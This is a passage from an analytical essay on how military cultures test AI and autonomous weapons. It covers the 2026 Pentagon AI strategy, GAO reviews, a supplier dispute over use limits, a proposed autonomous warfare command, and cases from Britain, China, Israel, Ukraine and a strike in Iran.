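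Researchers could use the cuts to compare the rival explanations by tracking the programs that left the list and those that stayed, separately for each service. If civilian oversight produces rigor, trials of the dropped programs should become less rigorous in all the services. If Rosen is right that advocates test to persuade other officers, trials of new and disputed weapons should change little. The comparison will be imperfect because DOT&E may have dropped the programs it expected to cause the least trouble.

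### Testing as a "blocker"

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026). The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that slow experiments and fielding, along with contracting, hiring and rules on sharing data. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Under the strategy, officials must weigh risks as if the country were at war.

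The strategy argues for speed on the grounds that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. Commercial models improve so quickly that a force using a model only months old could fall behind, so the strategy calls for giving users new models within 30 days of public release. Users would try them in the field and report problems within days. The strategy concludes that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

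Parts of this argument are sound. Delay can have serious consequences, as the missed chance to strike bin Laden in 2000 showed. Most of the department's AI is not a weapon, and a program that drafts letters can improve through use because its mistakes do little harm. Early trials by ordinary users would also have revealed the faults of the Mark 14 torpedo much sooner.

The same timetable is much harder to justify for software that helps choose targets. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 a day for 30 days, which is too many live trials for most weapons. User feedback can't replace these trials, because an operator who follows a wrong recommendation may never learn that it was wrong.

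The strategy's measures of success also favor adoption. They include how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Only the last might capture errors. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, so a commander has a financial reason to include an AI system whether or not it is ready.

Testing may not be the main cause of delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable equipment. Programs often blame problems found in tests, but GAO describes testing as an early warning of problems and traces many of the delays to unrealistic plans. It recommends bringing testers in earlier, testing in short cycles and getting users' feedback throughout. These changes could make programs both faster and better tested. The Pentagon fully accepted seven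 of the 13 recommendations, and in November 2025 Hegseth ordered reforms that included modern test facilities and less oversight of tests.

The president's June 2026 order supports testing more than the January strategy does. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, but also to test it rigorously. It calls for an AI test range and gives defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods. The services can therefore cite the order to justify thorough testing or the strategy to justify moving faster.

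### Ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, gives a rare look at how project teams handle such rules. It examines the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy. A 2021 memorandum set out the policy's six tenets, which call for oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things. GAO surveyed ten officials, each about one AI project. The projects included software that recognizes targets and software that supports tactical decisions.

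NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports the main answers:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The first answer may not be bad news, because a team that has identified risks has at least looked for them. The other four projects may be safer, or they may have had less scrutiny. The third answer is more worrying, because learned software can become less reliable when the battlefield changes, and only monitoring would detect this.

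Ten projects are too few to represent the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. GAO chose its cases rather than drawing them at random, and some were at an early stage, when a team may not yet have planned for monitoring. Most teams had taken at least initial steps toward following the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes the second result more starkly, as four projects with no requirements that matched the tenets.

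Several officials wanted more help from people who understood the policy. But Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division that provides this help had filled only three of its ten positions by February, or one person for every 126 uses of AI. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage, and the Pentagon agreed but had not acted by October 22.

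The division, which promotes careful use of AI, belongs to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Until August 2025 that office reported to the deputy secretary. It now reports to the under secretary for research, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive the rules the division promotes.

The Responsible AI policy was meant to speed adoption by giving users good reasons to trust a system. If officers respond to testing as the West Point cadets did, cutting tests could slow adoption, unless the services order people to use AI.

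### Which rules can the Pentagon change by itself?

Congress, the defense secretary and the secretary's staff are all civilians outside the services, but a rule's strength depends on which of them made it.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E approves operational test plans for major programs | Law | Congress |
| DOT&E oversees smaller and faster programs | DOT&E's own list | DOT&E |
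| Autonomous weapons go through realistic tests | Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon leaders, by rewriting the directive |
| Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary in urgent cases, with notice to Congress |
| AI projects follow the Responsible AI tenets | A 2021 memorandum | Pentagon leaders, and teams can already depart from it |

The law is strictest about the most expensive programs. A program for cheap drones may never cost enough to count as major, even if a service buys thousands of them. In its 2026 review of DOT&E, GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of faster programs, which are becoming more common.

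The strategy's public text does not mention Directive 3000.09. But the directive is not a law, so a board that can waive any non-statutory requirement might claim the power to waive it, including the tests that the directive's own waiver does not cover. Congress might not hear about such a waiver, since the new notification rule applies to waivers issued "under" the directive.

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would close this gap by putting the senior review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require:

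- a way for operators to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control;
- records of how the weapon selected its targets;
- a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behavior and near misses;
- a ban on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The services could learn most from the record of near misses, because each could see the others' faults before those faults killed anyone. The record would work only if units could report faults without fear of punishment.

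The provisions came largely from Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so its supporters evidently saw no conflict between adopting such weapons and testing them. The full Senate and the House of Representatives still had to agree on a text before any of this could become law. The bill would also give DOT&E more to do in a year when the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it without enough staff to carry out the required testing.

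### When the supplier wants the limit

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, the Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, and a legal battle followed.

Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) summarizes the two positions. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and did not accept that a private company could define those purposes. Anthropic considered some uses too harmful to enable for any contract.

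The Pentagon's position has a democratic argument, that voters can replace a government but not a company's managers, and a practical one, that a commander cannot plan around software its maker might switch off. In the supplier's favor, it may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and a lawful use can still be untested. But the supplier has a reputation to protect and does not bear the danger if troops lack a tool they need.

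The January strategy had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. The June memorandum went further, telling agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* assesses the memorandum, which many observers see as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

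Under these terms, a company that discovers a dangerous fault in a deployed model can no longer switch the model off or repair it without permission. But the ban on unapproved changes keeps test results useful, because a test of one version is poor evidence about another that the supplier has quietly modified.

Civilians at a company wanted a limit, and civilians in the government rejected it. The dispute therefore does not neatly pit cautious civilians against eager officers. The services' own preferences hardly appear in the public argument, so the case provides little evidence about their cultures.

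### A command for autonomous weapons

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. It is meant to address a buying system too slow for the technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). In July, Hegseth had already ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

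A team called Project Agincourt is planning the command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives its timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| December 31, 2026 | Discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress |
| January 7, 2027 | Nominate a commander |
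| October 1, 2027 | Begin initial operations |

The proposed command's powers include buying equipment and "service-like authorities". Most combatant commands use forces that the services have trained and equipped, but this one could do more of the training and equipping itself. Creating the command requires legislation. The planners note that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate powers he already has.

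Career fields could give robotics specialists a route to promotion that does not depend on officers with older skills, as the Bureau of Aeronautics helped to do for naval aviators. They would also give those specialists a stake in the success of autonomous weapons, so testing is likely to be most demanding in the command's first years and to weaken later.

The published timetable includes nothing about testing, and the mission statement emphasizes building affordable systems rapidly. The main question is whether the command would test its own weapons. If it designed, bought and tested them, it would resemble the torpedo station that worked for the Bureau of Ordnance. The services' test agencies could run the trials instead. They would be independent of the command, but their officers belong to services that may lose money and missions to it, so they might judge its weapons too harshly.

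The 2023 directive assigns the testing of autonomous weapons to the military departments, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command, which already buys some of its own equipment. Other combatant commanders must use autonomous weapons in line with how the weapons were tested, but the directive doesn't require them to run tests. If the new command is to buy its own weapons, the updated directive will have to assign the testing to that command or to someone else.

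An analyst will be able to judge how independent the command's testing is before the command fields any weapons. Its charter should show who can approve a weapon after a bad trial and who writes the testers' performance reports. If the commander does both, the only outside check on many of the command's cheaper weapons may be DOT&E, which has 30 civilians and no clear legal duty to examine those weapons.

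## Do the same features explain other countries, and forces at war?

Most of the evidence on the five features comes from the United States, where the public can learn more through Congress, auditors and open archives than most governments allow. Other armed forces are useful for comparison because they have different habits and face different pressures, but outsiders know much less about what they do.

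### Three countries, one set of technologies

In *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), Dima Adamsky compares how Soviet, American and Israeli forces responded to precision weapons, long-range sensors and the computers that connect them. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, the United States built such weapons for about a decade without rethinking how it would fight. Soviet theorists worked out a new way of winning before their country had the equipment. Israel used the weapons in battle before it developed a concept for them. Adamsky attributes the differences to national habits of thought. In his account, Soviet officers began with a theory of the whole war, Americans solved technical problems one at a time, and Israelis improvised and distrusted theory.

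Adamsky's subject is ideas about war, not testing, but his argument implies that each force would find a different kind of test natural.

| Country | What came first | Question a test would answer | Fault it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Theory | Does the weapon fit the plan for the whole campaign? | The weapon performs worse than the theory assumes |
| United States | Technology | Does the weapon meet its specification? | The weapon works but changes how its users behave |
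| Israel | Use in combat | Does the weapon help in this operation? | The weapon does harm that its users do not see |

Three countries are a small sample, and Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, points out that they are not independent observations. Soviet theorists were reacting to American weapons. Crosbie's *Book review/Compte rendu* notes that Israeli officers read the Soviet journals and followed American technology. They combined the two in Lebanon in 1982. Circumstances could also explain the order of events, since a country with a weak electronics industry can still write theory, and a country at war will use whatever it has.

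National habits can also change, so the Israelis' earlier distrust of theory would not have predicted how their army behaved a generation later. Crosbie's review describes how theories of high-technology war spread through the army in fashionable language that few officers understood, with disastrous results.

### Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets rules for nearly all British military AI, including decision-support systems. Teams must show that a system works across the conditions it was designed for, including realistic rare cases, and that it behaves safely outside them. After an update, they must test old behavior as well as new. They must also limit what the system can do, for example by area, time or function. Someone must monitor its performance in use, and a system that behaves unacceptably must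 come out of service until officials have reviewed it.

Like the American directive on autonomous weapons, JSP 936 sets no maximum failure rate. The evidence has to match the risk, and officials judge whether it does. The riskiest projects go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. But the level of approval depends on residual risk, the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. A team that overestimates its safeguards could therefore avoid review by the senior officials most likely to question them.

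JSP 936 tries to regulate culture by requiring defense organizations to make people of any rank feel safe discussing an AI system's problems. Because such an order is easy to issue, it shows only that the ministry recognizes the problem. The document's cover note describes the rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk.

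The best public evidence of compliance is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of assurance statements from across the department. Seventeen organizations, including the army, navy and air force, had each appointed a senior officer responsible for AI. The ministry said its progress was at a "formative stage" and that every organization's biggest difficulty was finding enough qualified people. The responsible officers do not test or certify systems themselves. The summary doesn't show how many systems passed or failed a test, or whether anyone had stopped a project.

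Outside assessments also find a gap between rules and practice. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that Britain still has no separate process for buying AI, so projects inherit assumptions made for hardware. A 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, summarized in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, identifies eight areas of difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate. They reviewed the rules but did not observe teams applying them, so their paper can show where compliance would be hard but not how often it fails.

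Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that the ministry has also granted "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls" to a new taskforce, which has £100 million to speed up military AI. The ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with an expert group. Drone Wars UK campaigns against such weapons. An exemption from financial controls need not mean an exemption from testing.

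Britain's three services share a government and a set of AI rules, so comparing them would be a good test of the cultural explanation. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the published summary combines the services' statements, and the ministry's risk assessment toolkit is not public either. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, had to group American allies by how much they had published, and warned that defense ministries differ in how open they are. Britain has moved ahead by that measure since 2021, but a longer rulebook may reflect a ministry's openness rather than its willingness to test.

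### China

Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by military officers and defense researchers. The officers and researchers worry about poor data, a lack of testing standards, vulnerable networks and whether commanders can trust systems that nobody can explain. If these doubts influence decisions, China will probably move more cautiously than its public ambitions for AI suggest.

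The Chinese Communist Party's wish to control the armed forces gives it a reason to limit autonomous weapons, but could also lead it to favor automation. The armed forces answer to the Party rather than to the state, and political officers share command with military ones. A weapon that chooses its own targets could start a clash that the Party does not want. But Chinese leaders have publicly criticized some commanders as unable to judge a situation or make operational decisions. They may consider software that follows instructions from Beijing safer than an officer who might misunderstand or disobey.

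Control from above could therefore produce both tight limits and weak testing. Officers would have to ask permission before using a weapon but might be afraid to report that it had failed a trial. Chinese forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so they also have little combat experience to help them correct a bad test.

China's diplomatic statements are a poor guide to its practice. It has told the United Nations that it would support a ban on some autonomous weapons, but its 2018 definition covered only weapons with several extreme properties at once. One of these was that nobody could stop the weapon after launch, so a weapon with an off switch would not be covered.

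The journal articles are also limited evidence. A researcher who describes a problem may be asking for money to solve it, and censors and editors decide what is published. Foreign scholars choose which articles to translate, and a Chinese term for "reliable" or "controllable" may be broader than the English one. The articles show that some officers recognize the problems of machine-learning software, but not that the armed forces test for them.

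### Israel

The best-known account of Israeli targeting software in Gaza is an investigation by Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six intelligence officers described Lavender, which rated how likely a person was to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Another system, Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. The officers said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved its widespread use about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found about 90% of them correct.

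If this account is right, the army did test Lavender. A check of 300 random cases with 90% correct would put the true rate between about 86% and 93%, which is precise enough for a decision. Commanders would also have known to expect roughly 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 names. The sources said commanders allowed strikes on low-ranking suspects that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians each. The problem was therefore the limit commanders chose, rather than ignorance of the error rate.

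The 90% figure may be too high. One source said the training examples included civil defense workers employed by the Hamas government. If the people checking the sample defined membership just as loosely, they would have counted some civilians as correct answers.

The army replied that it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. In 2023, it said the aim of Gospel was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Agreement is a weak measure of accuracy, because an analyst who accepts every recommendation will produce a perfect match.

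Kahn and colleagues base their view that commanders' rules mattered more than hasty operators on a December 2024 Washington Post report by Elizabeth Dwoskin. Better training might help a careless operator, but it would not change the result if operators were correctly applying a permissive rule.

Dwoskin also quoted former commanders who thought that the intelligence service's emphasis on technology had made it harder for analysts to get warnings to senior officers before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. This is direct evidence of how the service handled bad news before the war. But the commanders spoke after a disaster, when everyone involved had reasons to blame someone else.

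Nearly everything known about Lavender comes from anonymous officers, whose testimony mostly reached foreign readers in translation, and from the army, which is selective about the claims it denies. Nobody outside the army has seen the sample, the scoring or the written rules.

### Ukraine

Ukraine tests many of its drones in combat. Crews tell manufacturers what failed, and the manufacturers change the design, sometimes within weeks. Under a government scheme, units earn points for hits confirmed on video and can exchange the points for more drones. Manufacturers whose drones do not work should soon lose customers.

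A drone tested at the front faces the same conditions as a drone in service, conditions that ordinary trials cannot reproduce. Crews quickly discover that jamming cuts a video link or that batteries fail in the cold. They also have a strong reason to complain, because a failed drone may leave them exposed to attack.

But frontline feedback rarely produces a failure rate. Forty confirmed hits would be an 80% success rate over 50 flights, but only 10% over 400. A 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar reported that software for the last part of the flight raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An improvement that large is probably real, but crews may have used the new drones on easier targets, and no independent tester controlled the comparison.

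Feedback also misses mistakes that crews never see. A video that ends on impact may not show who was inside a vehicle, and the rewards favor hits over careful decisions not to strike. Civilians have fled much of the front line, so a recognition program could work well there and still be dangerous in a crowded city.

Ukraine has kept some limits on autonomy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian companies interviewed keep a person in charge of the final strike because they consider the risk to bystanders too high. They are showing restraint under extreme pressure, but if poor performance is part of the reason, the limit may disappear when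 the software improves.

These companies want foreign customers, and combat experience is their best advertisement. Ukraine also has good reason to hide its weapons' faults from Russia. Readers abroad are therefore more likely to hear about successes than failures.

### The United States in Iran

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. The building was once part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guards naval base, but a fence went up between them at some point between 2013 and 2016. Just Security reports that a preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible and traced the error to outdated intelligence.

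US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the campaign, used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Officials told Klare (*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026) that the software helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. American policy still required people to select every target.

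No public evidence establishes that Maven proposed the school as a target. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But a New York Times report, carried by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, says Claude does not directly create targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people for the mistake.

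The history of the database is clearer. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times but never corrected the entry. Officers are supposed to check old target data against newer images, and a current image would have shown a playground and brightly painted walls.

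Repeated reviews help only if they draw on different evidence. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 90% chance of noticing an outdated entry, about one such entry in 1,000 will get past all three. If they all rely on the same old file, one in ten could. The depth checks on the Mark 14 torpedo failed for the same reason.

Speed made independent checking harder. Drone Wars UK quotes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that Centcom had reassessed more than 1,000 potential targets in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier wars. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven let staff move faster than they could validate each step. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, an Army corps using Maven had needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller staff is more efficient,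 but far fewer people have a chance to notice a mistake.

According to Bloomberg's sources, some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Researchers call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no alert. The West Point experiment measured only the opposite error, in which people follow wrong advice, so the cadets' good results are weak evidence about the kind of mistake the officials described.

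The Pentagon did have some test data on Maven. According to 2024 figures cited by Air Force Times, it identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fewer than 30% in bad conditions. The software may have improved since then, but even perfect recognition of buildings would not reveal that a school now occupied a former naval building. Testing the whole process with deliberately outdated database entries might have exposed that kind of error.

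The Pentagon had also weakened its other checks. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes improvements that US forces had made in recent years, including using multiple intelligence sources and adding teams that advised on nearby civilians. ProPublica reports that in 2025 officials sidelined a wider plan to reduce civilian deaths. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Centcom's team for this work shrank from ten people to one. A full team would have had someone assigned to look for such errors, though it might still have missed this one.

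Centcom has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir has added a feature that looks for reasons to reject a target, which will help only if it can access information like the analyst's 2019 note. An official told KEYT that investigators had submitted their findings to Centcom in April, and that the failures went back years and involved several layers of the process. More than six months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published a report, so the best accounts depend on anonymous officials who may be protecting their own agencies.

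### Does war override culture or expose it?

If war overrides culture, forces with different habits should start to behave alike under similar pressure. Ukraine offers some support for this. Its armed forces grew out of the Soviet military, so by Adamsky's argument they should put theory before practice. Instead they learn by using weapons, much as he says Israelis do. But many of the people who build Ukraine's drones came from civilian companies, and they may have brought a different culture with them.

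In the American case, the war mostly exposed the effects of earlier choices. The Pentagon had sidelined its plan to reduce civilian deaths the year before, its AI strategy had listed testing as a "blocker" seven weeks before the first strikes, and the analyst's note had been stranded since 2019. Staff then had to check a thousand targets in a few days. But civilians made the first two choices, and Centcom draws its staff from every service, so the case is weak evidence about any one service's culture.

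War also changes what commanders will accept. The Israeli officers said that before October 2023 the army had reserved this kind of strike on a person's home for senior militants and had checked each case at length. The United States also lowered a standard in an emergency when it fielded the Predator in 2001. But Britain is loosening some controls without being at war, so fear of falling behind may be enough to make a military relax its standards.

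Of the five features, whether failures harm the users fits these cases best. Ukrainian crews report drones that fail them. In Gaza and Minab, the people who suffered from a wrong target could not correct the system. But the difference might also come from how visible the failures are. Ukrainian crews can see most of theirs on a screen, while a destroyed school may look like a successful strike to the staff who ordered it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to find mistakes that a force could see clearly but that harmed only outsiders, then check whether the force changed anything.

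The war in Iran might eventually allow such a comparison. American and Israeli forces both used Maven there, according to a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If both governments opened their target files, researchers could compare how often each force rejected a proposed target and what each did after learning it had hit the wrong one.
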